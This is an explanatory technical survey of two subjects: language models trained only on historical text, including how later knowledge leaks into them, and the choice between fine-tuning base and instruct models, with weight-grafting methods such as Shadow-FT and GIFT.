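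In the real experiment, the fine-tuned models leaked more by both measures. Two sentences tested on the models for 1750–1820 show the difference. One ends with police towing a vehicle to a car "pound", a sense the dictionary dates to 1970. The fine-tuned model ranked "pound" as the most likely word, while the model trained from scratch did not rank it in the top 100. The other is about someone who won three gold and a "silver", meaning a medal, a sense dated to 1960. The fine-tuned model again ranked the right word first, but the scratch model also ranked it about thirteenth on average. Its training data could not have included this sense of "silver", but "gold" is a strong hint. Fittschen and colleagues treat "silver" as a good guess and "pound" as a leak, because the sentence about the car offers no such hint to a reader from 1820.

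Size could still account for some of this, since normalising may not fully correct for a model 23 times larger. But the researchers also fine-tuned a released BabyLlama-2 model, which has the same architecture as their scratch models and was pretrained on only 10 million tokens of modern text. It also leaked more than the scratch models and predicted the historical text less well, so even a little modern pretraining leaves some later knowledge behind.

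The boundaries between historical periods are approximate because a language model estimated when each book was written. On a hand-checked sample, its estimates were within ten years for 81% of works. A misdated novel could mix text from neighbouring periods, but a model would not learn from it about much later practices, such as police towing cars.

### Whether a modern model can pass for an old one

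A convincing imitation would be enough for many purposes, and much cheaper. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested how close an imitation could get. They asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, giving it the date and either one or 20 examples. They compared it with GPT-1914, a model of 774 million parameters trained from scratch on 26.5 billion tokens of books from 1880 to 1914.

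A smaller model, trained to predict when a text was published, then dated the continuations. The researchers compared the distribution of its predicted dates with the distribution for real passages, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-1914, which was trained on no modern text, scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with 20, so more examples did not help. But the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages, slightly better than GPT-1914.

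A program that only estimates dates can miss a great deal, so the researchers turned to human readers. They picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany. Another discussed beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. The researchers wrote a question for each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the questions and answers, and tested it only on questions it had not trained on.

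Expert readers first judged answers one at a time. They found 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible for 1914, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. But they found the task hard and agreed only moderately, even with doctorates and time to look things up. New readers then saw four unlabelled answers to each question and had to pick the one from a real historical source:

| Source of the answer | Times chosen | Share |
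|---|---|---|
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

If readers had been unable to tell the fine-tuned answers from the real ones, they would have chosen each about 64 times. Fine-tuning cost $29.50 in total and clearly helped, but readers still detected a difference. Underwood and colleagues therefore tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may need pretraining on period text.

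We can't tell from the counts what gave the fine-tuned answers away. It could have been a modern fact or attitude, or a weak argument. Later work makes the last explanation more plausible. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 866 questions from texts published between 1831 and 1930. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period text made its style far more authentic but its writing less coherent, and its score on filling gaps in passages fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

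### talkie and its modern twin

The largest test so far of training from scratch is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) chose that date because works published through 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. Training took about 2 × 10²² operations, a twelfth of the number used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model. Collecting and cleaning the text was probably harder than training the model.

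talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Only the training text differs between the two models, a comparison that most work on historical models lacks. talkie did worse on average in standard tests. Removing questions that a reader in 1930 could not have understood roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

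On historical questions the order reverses. One part of *Chronologic* checks whether a model gives a real period answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Model | Filling gaps in passages | Writing for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Its modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
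| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |

Fine-tuning brought Qwen, a modern 7-billion-parameter model, close to talkie at filling gaps, where style matters a lot. It helped much less with writing for a particular social context and slightly lowered the knowledge score. Qwen is smaller than talkie, so the comparison with the twin is fairer.

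When models write their own answers, the best modern ones score far higher than historical ones. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 for writing in context, on a scale where real period answers average 90, while talkie's instruct version scored 32.9. This weakens the 2025 finding that prompting doesn't work, at least for models with strong reasoning. The modern models still exaggerate the period, using too many "thees" and "thous" and making women too pious. That may be tolerable in a classroom chatbot, but a historian who wants to know how likely a claim would have seemed in 1913 needs probabilities unaffected by hindsight, which convincing writing can't supply.

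### Leaks in the training text

Training from scratch limits a model to the information in its training text, but old collections contain newer material than their labels suggest. A library may record the wrong date, or an old book may carry a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents for anachronisms, but an earlier 7-billion-parameter talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned something about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

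Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two such leaks to their likely sources. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, yet it had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. This probably came from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. Library records dated every volume to 1882, so volumes published after 1913 passed the filter. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

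Luo and colleagues also asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. For events after 1930, talkie's instruct version gave correct information that was not in the question in 0.9% of cases, or about nine events. It did not also give the correct year in any of them. Leakage on this scale would hardly matter for a study of everyday manners, but it could invalidate a test of whether a model can foresee a particular war.

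### How post-training lets the present back in

No text from 1930 contains conversations with an AI assistant, and most instruction datasets would introduce modern facts and habits. Levine and colleagues therefore made their first instruction examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette guides, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. For example, a recipe's title is easily turned into a request, with the recipe as the answer.

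This wasn't enough to make talkie follow instructions well, so it next went through preference training, in which it answered newly written prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers. The rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Talkie wrote every answer in this stage, so Claude added no modern sentences, but Claude's ratings determined which of talkie's habits grew stronger. A modern judge is likely to reward answers that resemble a modern assistant's, and after this training the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles.

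Finally, Levine and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie and fine-tuned talkie on a selection of them, so a modern model also shaped the conversations' topics and flow. The researchers accept that this kind of training makes talkie behave anachronistically, and hope to use historical base models as judges in future.

The traces seem to lie more in manner than in facts. In the test by Luo and colleagues, talkie's base version showed knowledge of 8.8% of events before its cutoff and 0.3% of those after it, while the instruct version showed knowledge of 53.3% and 0.9%. The ratio of the second figure to the first, which Fittschen and colleagues use as a measure, is about 0.034 before post-training and 0.017 after. Post-training made talkie much better at expressing knowledge it already had, and there is no sign that it added knowledge of later events. However, the post-cutoff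 figures rest on about three events for the base version and nine for the instruct version, and a test of events would not detect modern values.

Modern text entered Mr. Chatterbox, a Victorian chatbot, more directly. Trip Venturella trained the 340-million-parameter model from scratch on 28,035 British books from 1837 to 1899, about 2.93 billion tokens. Plays and dialogue from the books didn't teach it to converse, so he had Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini write example conversations for training. Willison (2026), in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, points out that this weakens the claim that nothing after 1899 went into the model. He also found it hard to get a useful answer from the model.

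TypewriterLM was fine-tuned with the strictest approach. Every word of an example answer had to come from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and a fine-tuned copy of TypewriterLM wrote the rest. The best version of TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of earlier events with the correct year, compared with 34.5% for talkie. The stricter method can't explain the whole gap, because talkie is nearly twice as large and was trained on almost five times as much text.

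### Other uses, and the cost in fluency

The same reasoning applies to any project that needs knowledge to be absent, not just unlikely to appear. In finance, researchers test a trading strategy by applying it to past years, and a model that has read about a crash will look good at predicting it. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) proposes a remedy for large models that takes less compute than training from scratch. The method fine-tunes one small model on the information to forget and another on the information to keep, then uses the two to adjust the large model's next-token scores. This may be enough for some tests, but the large model's weights still contain knowledge of the later years.

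Levine and colleagues used talkie to study whether models solve programming tests by remembering similar programs. After seeing examples, talkie could write a few correct lines of Python, although its training text came from before digital computers. Its successes were one-line programs or small edits, such as changing a plus to a minus to reverse a cipher. Programming was unusually easy to exclude because text can be filtered by date, whereas a subject scattered through text of every period would be much harder to filter out.

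How much performance a model loses when later text is excluded depends heavily on how much suitable text exists. For *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Malamud, Kelly and colleagues had a trillion tokens of dated web text for models covering 2013 to 2024. Their models, with up to 4 billion parameters, substantially narrowed the gap to unrestricted models. Historical projects have far less text. Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models from Göttlich's group with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, used 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project for Polish.

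Old text is also less useful per token, because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages and makes mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

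On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, talkie scored 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about an eighth of its size, scored 48.8%, and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%. Some of the gap between talkie and Qwen3-4B comes from the wording of the test. When Luo and colleagues had a subset of the questions rewritten in the prose of around 1800, Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0% and talkie reached 52.3%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which would help, but the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on almost six trillion.

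## Fine-tuning the base model or the instruct model

Most projects don't need to keep modern knowledge out, so they can start from released weights. When both versions are available, the instruct model is usually the better start for a narrow task with a modest dataset. The base model makes more sense for people who want varied prose, have only plain text to train on, or plan to do all the post-training themselves. The evidence for this is weaker than online advice suggests. Few experiments train both versions on the same data, and those that do mostly find small differences after training.

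### What each version brings

Suppose a company has 200 support tickets with good replies and wants a model that answers new tickets in the same way. An instruct model already answers the customer instead of continuing the ticket, stops when it has finished, follows a conversation over several turns and refuses some harmful requests. It only has to learn the company's products and tone from the 200 replies. A base model would have to learn all of those behaviours from the replies as well. At 200 tokens each, the replies total 40,000 tokens, whereas the Allen Institute used 3.4 billion for the direct-answer stage of Olmo 3 alone.

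Support tickets rarely contain requests that the model should refuse, so a base model won't learn refusals from them, which is easy to overlook. Microsoft withheld the base version of Phi-4 because of safety concerns, according to *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025). An instruct model may also lose its habits during fine-tuning. Direct fine-tuning damaged instruct models in experiments with a grafting method called GIFT.

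An instruct model also has its own style. A publisher who wants a model to continue novels would have to train away the assistant's tidy explanations and helpful tone, while a base model has much less of this style to remove.

Model names can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, and its instruct version has "Instruct" in the name. But Qwen3-8B has been post-trained, and its base version is Qwen3-8B-Base, as the list in Thinking Machines' *Model Lineup* shows. Researchers also often use "base model" to mean whatever model they started from.

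### Plain text, dialogues and chat templates

Support tickets with replies are already dialogues, which suits an instruct model. The training program puts each one into the model's chat template and usually computes the loss only on the assistant's words, so the model learns to write replies rather than complaints. It should use the template from the model's post-training, because the model has learned to behave as an assistant in response to that template's markers. With a different template, some of the fine-tuning data goes toward teaching the model the new markers.

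A base model usually isn't tied to a chat template, so its developer can choose one. *What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?*, a guide from the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, pairs base models with simple instruction formats such as Alpaca, and instruct models with conversational formats such as ChatML. The base model also has to learn where a reply ends. If the training examples lack an end marker, it may answer the ticket and then write the customer's next message too. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends putting every training example in the format the model will receive in use.

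Manuals and reports contain no dialogue. Continued pretraining on them suits a base model, which has only learned to continue text, but the model still needs supervised fine-tuning before it can answer tickets. The same training makes an instruct model less likely to answer a prompt and more likely to continue it like a document. A company with a few manuals and no plans for further post-training would probably do better to turn the manuals into questions and answers, as talkie's developers did with old cookbooks, and fine-tune an instruct model on those.

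### Choosing by the number of examples

As a rule of thumb, Unsloth recommends the instruct model for fewer than 300 examples, either model for 300 to 1,000 good ones, and the base model for more than 1,000. The rule is plausible, since a large enough dataset could teach the assistant's habits by itself, leaving the instruct model with little advantage. But Unsloth cites no experiment for these numbers, and the same guide recommends starting with instruct models and trying both where possible.

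Thinking Machines, which runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, recommends base models only for research or for customers who will run the full post-training themselves, and an already post-trained model for a particular task or field, regardless of dataset size. Its newer *Models & Pricing* page keeps this division and suggests a hybrid model, which can answer with or without written reasoning, for task-specific work. A company with 5,000 support tickets would get opposite advice from the two toolmakers. Thinking Machines' advice is better, because 5,000 one-turn replies contain no examples of long conversations or refusals.

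The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much text there is to learn from. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Answer tokens per example differed between datasets by a factor of about 20. At that ratio, 1,000 short examples hold as much answer text as 50 long ones. Tripling the number of examples lowered the loss in every experiment, but how much it fell depended mostly on the dataset. A single threshold for the number of examples is therefore unlikely to work for all datasets.

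Controlled tests of the two thresholds are hard to find. O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008 runs to compare learning rates and batch sizes on nine models, but they don't list the choice between base and instruct as a variable. They call all nine "base models", though one is Qwen3-32B, which has no released base. If all the Qwen models had been through post-training and the Llama models had not, as the usual names suggest, the runs accidentally compare the two starting points. Qwen and Llama models of similar size reached a similar loss after training on 5,000 examples. That would suggest that the starting point mattered little, but the two families differ in too many other ways for this to be more than weak evidence.

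### Why released models are a poor guide

One might simply test both released versions on the task and fine-tune the better one. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested base and instruct versions without any further training. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem and got credit if any attempt was right. Some of the percentages were:

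| Model | Base, no worked examples | Instruct, no worked examples | Base, 8 worked examples | Instruct, 8 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B was 32.67 percentage points ahead of the instruct version. With eight worked examples, its lead fell to 3.86 points. The instruct version moved ahead only for the three Qwen3 models, while the base versions of the larger models from other families still did slightly better.

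The researchers generated the 20 attempts differently for base and instruct models. For base models, they took the 20 most likely first tokens and continued each one separately, so every attempt began differently. For instruct models, they sampled answers at a temperature of 0.05, which almost always selects the most likely token. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, this temperature reduces the chance of the second to about 1 in 3,300. An instruct model's 20 attempts would therefore often have been nearly identical.

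The prompts differed too. Instruct models had to give their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, while base models could write freely and a small helper model picked out the answer. Trouble with the JSON format probably explains much of the gap. Without examples, the instruct versions of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 all scored between 67 and 70%, although Kimi-K2 has a trillion parameters and Qwen3-8B has eight billion. Models that different are unlikely to be equally good at mathematics, so something in the test probably limited all their scores.

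Munjal and colleagues also report that most base models did better on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, but some of these figures look like copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, and the base Qwen3-0.6B with one worked example has the same scores in every category as the base Qwen3-8B with none.

Grading can also change the result. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another. Plečko and colleagues avoided most of these problems by reading the probabilities that models gave to fixed answers to questions about the US population, such as how common diabetes is in a given group. Instruction tuning made no substantial difference there, helping some models and hurting others.

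Even a perfect test of the released models would not show which one will perform better after fine-tuning. An instruct model that loses points for breaking a format can learn the format from a few hundred examples, and a base model that rambles can learn to stop. The choice between them depends on how much of the initial difference remains after training.

### Intern-S1's comparison

*Intern-S1* (2025) describes a scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory with 241 billion parameters, which started from an existing Qwen3 model and went through continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens. Before this expensive run, the team compared the base and instruct versions of a small model as starting points. They fine-tuned each version directly, and in two further runs they put each through continued pretraining before fine-tuning. Starting from the instruct version gave an advantage only on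 the coding benchmark.

The team's explanation is that post-training can either activate an ability the base model already has or add a new one. New fine-tuning can activate an existing ability equally well from either model, but when post-training has added an ability, the instruct model keeps a lead that ordinary fine-tuning data won't make up. They guess that post-training had added coding skill to their small model and had mostly activated existing knowledge in other fields.

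This fits the results, but the team inferred the added coding skill from the same lead it is supposed to explain. An independent check would be to give the base model some worked examples and many attempts before any fine-tuning. If it sometimes succeeds, the ability is probably already there. The tests by Munjal and colleagues are more useful for this than for ranking the models. On MATH-500, the base version of Llama3-3B solved only 29% of problems in 20 varied attempts, while the instruct version solved 67% in 20 nearly identical ones. Post-training seems to have added some ability there, and someone building a mathematics tutor on that model should start from the instruct version. For Llama3-70B, the instruct version led by 7 points or less, depending on the grader.

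The experiment used one small model, and the team doesn't mention tuning the learning rate separately for the base and instruct versions. Still, it is one of the few direct comparisons, and it made the team confident enough to treat an instruct model as an acceptable starting point even for continued pretraining. They followed that with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could restore any assistant habits the model had lost.

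### Output variety and reinforcement learning

The Intern-S1 team also worried that an instruct model would give too narrow a range of answers for reinforcement learning. They measured entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one next token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. On a set of mathematics prompts, entropy was 0.19 for the model that started from a base model and 0.15 for the one that started from an instruct model. If entropy was calculated with natural logarithms and only two tokens were ever possible, the more likely token would have a probability of about 95.3% at an entropy of 0.19 and about 96.5% at 0.15.

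Reinforcement learning needs some variety in a model's answers because it works by comparing their scores. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times. If every attempt makes the same mistake, all eight get the same score and there is no better answer to reinforce. A correct method that the model uses 5% of the time has a 34% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts. If the model uses it only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 8%.

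The team considered a gap of 0.04 small enough to offset by adjusting the reinforcement learning settings. However, only the instruct model had gone through continued pretraining before fine-tuning, so some of the gap may come from that extra stage.

The stages of post-training reduce variety by different amounts, which matters when intermediate checkpoints are available. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares the variety of answers from Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning removed 62% of the base model's diversity on average. Fine-tuning that reasoning model to answer directly narrowed the loss to 38%, so further fine-tuning can restore some variety, although this stage used far more data than most companies have. Preference training then reduced variety more in the direct-answer model than in the reasoning model, so someone who wants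 an assistant with a wider range could start from the checkpoint just before preference training.

Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept at least 71% of the diversity on every task, with a median of 94%. This supports starting from the base model when a long run of reinforcement learning will follow. However, lower diversity isn't always a loss, because answers naturally become more alike when most of them are correct. The reasoning model kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it got 92% of the answers right, and 54% on geometry problems, where it got half of them right.

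The narrowing from instruction tuning is a greater drawback for prose. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compares models with human writing along several dimensions of style. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human range, while the instruct version wrote some texts in almost the same style as each other. With GPT-3.5, instruction tuning hardly changed the style of informational writing but moved fiction further from its usual style. A company that wants product manuals may lose nothing by starting from an instruct model, but a fiction publisher has good reason to try the base model.

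### Other experiments and full post-training

An instruct model's head start can shrink during reinforcement learning. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) studies models trained to work out what a user wants and then write a personalised answer. Instruct models learned this faster and levelled off earlier, but base models from the same families gradually narrowed the gap, leaving the instruct models with a modest final advantage. An instruct model is therefore the better choice when only a short training run is possible.

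The source of the training data may also matter. Many people have a large model write their examples, and *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small base models had more trouble than small instruct models learning from a large model's answers or from long reasoning traces. The experiment compared kinds of training data, so it doesn't show whether the base or instruct models scored higher, but it gives people with a small model and machine-written examples another reason to prefer the instruct version.

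A model that has had heavy reinforcement learning may be a worse starting point than an ordinary instruct model. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) argues, citing earlier work, that such training leaves a reasoning model less able to adapt to a new field, and it therefore uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model gained more than 15 percentage points from fine-tuning, which shows that an instruct model can learn a new specialty but not that a base model would have learned less. Thinking Machines recommends hybrid and reasoning models for many of the same uses, and only comparing the models on the same data could settle the disagreement.

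The instruct model's learned behavior is less useful to a team that will redo post-training anyway, but redoing it takes a lot of work. *RedOne* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, built through continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens, supervised fine-tuning on millions of examples and preference training. The continued pretraining raised the 7-billion-parameter version's final score on social-network tasks from 65.0 to 66.9 and lowered its general score from 64.4 to 63.8. The original Qwen2.5 model scored 52.9 on the social-network tasks, so most of the improvement came from the later stages.

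Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned both RedOne and the Qwen2.5 instruct model on single tasks. RedOne scored 8 points higher at correcting search queries and between 0.3 and 2.2 points higher on the other five tasks. It had already trained on several of these tasks, so the small leads are less impressive. A company without billions of tokens of its own would lose little on most such tasks by fine-tuning a general instruct model.

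### Testing both on the same data

Because the published comparisons are so inconclusive, a developer who has both versions should fine-tune both, which is cheap for a small model. Thinking Machines charges $1.463 per million training tokens for both Qwen3.5-9B and its base version. The best learning rate for one version may not suit the other, so the developer could try three rates on each. With a dataset of 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each, or 2 million tokens, training each version once at each rate would cost about $18 in total.

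The base and instruct models should each have a template that suits them, and people or a reliable grader should compare their finished answers. Held-out loss is a risky way to choose between them. O'Neill and colleagues found that it ranked quality well among runs with the same model, dataset and method, but not across model families. The test set should also include some requests from outside the training task, such as a follow-up question or something the model ought to refuse, since starting from the instruct model is most likely to help there.

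OpenAI suggests fine-tuning on half the data and then on all of it to estimate how much more examples would help. It expects roughly the same gain from each doubling. Doing this for both the base and instruct models would test the rule of thumb. If the base model is behind by four points on 500 examples and by two on 1,000, it may catch up at about 2,000. If the gap stays the same, collecting more tickets is unlikely to make the base model the better choice.

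The base version of a model may not stay available for fine-tuning. Tinker retired the base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in June 2026, and by autumn it listed only two base models.

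## Training an update on the base model and adding it to the instruct model

A developer who has both the base and instruct versions of a model can train the base model on the new data, then add the resulting change in weights to the instruct model. This method, called grafting, is meant to add knowledge while preserving the instruct model's behaviour as an assistant. In most published tests it does less damage than fine-tuning the instruct model directly, although the largest benefits come from tests whose settings put direct fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Its main drawback is that new behaviour can be weaker than with direct fine-tuning.

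### The procedure

The update, Δ, is the change that training makes to the base model's weights. After full fine-tuning, the developer computes Δ by subtracting the original weights from the new ones. LoRA learns Δ separately from the original weights, so this step isn't needed. Adding Δ to the instruct model's weights produces a model that nobody has run before, so the developer also has to test it.

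A model with only two weights is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Instruct | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Base after fine-tuning | 2.3 | −1.1 |

The update is (0.3, −0.1), and adding it to the instruct model gives (2.4, −0.9). The instruction difference is (0.1, 0.2). Adding both changes to the base model gives the same weights, since 2.0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.4 and −1.0 − 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.9. Grafting therefore amounts to training the base model on the new data and then reusing the old post-training instead of repeating it. This is an approximation, because real post-training would not make exactly the same change to the updated base model.

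Adding the two sets of weight changes does not exactly add their effects on the output. Suppose this tiny network multiplies its two weights to produce its output. The base model outputs −2.00. Post-training raises that by 0.32 and fine-tuning lowers it by 0.53, so if the effects simply added up, the grafted model would output −2.21. Instead, it outputs 2.4 × −0.9 = −2.16. The 0.05 difference comes from multiplying the post-training changes by the fine-tuning changes. Halving both sets of changes would cut this error to a quarter, so grafting should work best when both are small. In a real network, with billions of weights in dozens of layers, nobody can work out the error in advance, and only experiments can show whether it matters.

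### From task vectors to Shadow-FT

*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this arithmetic to turn Llama 2 into a Chinese-speaking assistant. It built on work by Ilharco and colleagues, who subtracted a pretrained model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy and called the difference a task vector. Adding this vector to a model can teach it the task, and subtracting it can make the model forget the task.

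Huang's group trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and then added the instruction difference, which they called the chat vector. GPT-4 gave this model's answers to 80 questions a score of 7.03 out of 10. A model trained the usual way, with the same Chinese pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese examples, scored 6.13. Llama 2's chat version scored 6.46 after going through both stages. The model that had both the fine-tuning and the chat vector scored highest, at 7.37.

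The chat vector also preserved the model's English. In a test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the usual method reduced the English score to 1.64, while the model with the chat vector scored 7.04, not far below the original chat model's 7.91. But the vector sometimes also transferred the chat model's habit of answering in English. With the chat vector added, another Chinese version of Llama 2 answered only 21% of a set of safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector fixed this, but also made the model much worse at following instructions if it had not been fine-tuned first. GPT-4 assigned all of these quality scores, with no human judges.

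Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, turned the idea into a general method for fine-tuning instruct models. They were encouraged by how similar base and instruct weights are. Their measure of the gap is

σ = Σ|W_base − W_inst| / (Σ|W_base| + Σ|W_inst|)

For Llama 3.1 8B, σ averages 0.016. Because the denominator adds up the weights of both models, the typical difference is about 3% of the size of either model's weights. In the two-weight example, σ is 0.3 / 5.9, or about 0.05. Every pair that Wu and colleagues measured had a lower σ, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

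The small difference between the base and instruct models' weights makes it plausible that an update trained on the base model will work on the instruct model, but doesn't show that it will. That 3% difference turns a model that just continues text into an assistant, so small changes in weights can matter a great deal.

The better evidence is a comparison in which the researchers trained seven Qwen and Llama models on 2,000 general instruction examples and tested them on 19 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge. Grafting gave all seven models their highest average score. Qwen3-4B scored 68.0 untouched, 65.7 after direct fine-tuning and 69.4 after grafting. For Llama 3.1 8B the scores were 54.8, 56.0 and 56.2, so direct fine-tuning did nearly as well. In further tests on Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B, direct fine-tuning did slightly better than grafting, which contradicts the paper's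 claim that grafting is consistently ahead. After the researchers searched for good training settings, direct fine-tuning usually did little harm and sometimes helped.

Wu's team also found that at the start of training on Qwen3-8B, the instruct model's loss on the training examples was 22.6% higher than the base model's, and its gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update, was 3.25 times as large. They take this as a sign that post-training makes a model resist new data. But the difference may just reflect style, since an instruct model gives a lower probability to answers that don't match its own. Some early updates in direct fine-tuning may therefore go toward replacing one style with another.

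A small medical fine-tuning experiment suggests that grafting the base model's update onto the instruct model combines the strengths of both. The instruct version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 32.2 on average before training and 31.4 after direct fine-tuning. The base model scored 30.1 after fine-tuning on the same data. The grafted model scored highest, at 34.9.

### GIFT

Other researchers had less success with plain grafting. In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,000 worked mathematics problems and found that Shadow-FT lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 instruct models at all six sizes tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They argue that many words in a worked solution could easily have been different, and that learning those words adds noise to the update.

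GIFT tries to reduce this noise. It still trains the base model, but first it runs the instruct model over each training answer and records qₜ, the probability that the instruct model gives to each token. It then multiplies the base model's loss on each token by that probability:

L = −Σₜ qₜ log P_base(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. Suppose a solution contains "Therefore" where the instruct model would have written "So", and later the number 12. The instruct model gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.05 and "12" a probability of 0.9, while the base model's losses on them are 3.0 and 0.2. In ordinary fine-tuning, "Therefore" accounts for 94% of the loss on these two tokens. GIFT reduces the losses to 0.15 and 0.18, so the number now counts for slightly more than the connecting word.

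Across more than 500,000 tokens of real training data, those to which the instruct model gave a low probability accounted for 79.7% of the loss before weighting and 29.6% after. Calculating the weights for 2,000 examples took about two minutes on a consumer graphics card.

GIFT had the best average in every comparison below:

| Model and subject | Untouched instruct model | Direct fine-tuning | Shadow-FT | GIFT |
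|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, mathematics | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 68.8 |

Results differed between the training task and related ones, which the medical average doesn't show. The models were trained on 10,000 questions from MedMCQA, one of the three medical tests. On new MedMCQA questions, Shadow-FT did slightly worse than direct fine-tuning, scoring 55.9 against 57.9, while the untouched model scored 57.4. On MedQA, a different set of medical exam questions, Shadow-FT did far better, scoring 65.6 against 50.0 for direct fine-tuning. GIFT scored highest on both.

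#### How fair the comparison is

Direct fine-tuning halved the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B, but the experiment's settings may account for part of the drop. Training on 2,000 examples at a batch size of 256 takes only about eight updates, and the learning rate was still rising to its peak during roughly the first one. Every method used the same learning rate, 0.0002. If that rate suited the base model but was too high for the instruct model, direct fine-tuning would do better with a lower one. Ruan and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 1, so the models often chose less likely tokens, and they acknowledge that this magnifies the damage.

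The loss was much smaller in the Shadow-FT experiments. Qwen3-8B was trained directly on two collections of mathematics problems separately, at the same learning rate, and its mathematics average fell from 74.5 to 72.6 with one and 72.1 with the other. The model, data and tests were different, so these results don't explain the 20-point loss, but they show that such a loss isn't inevitable.

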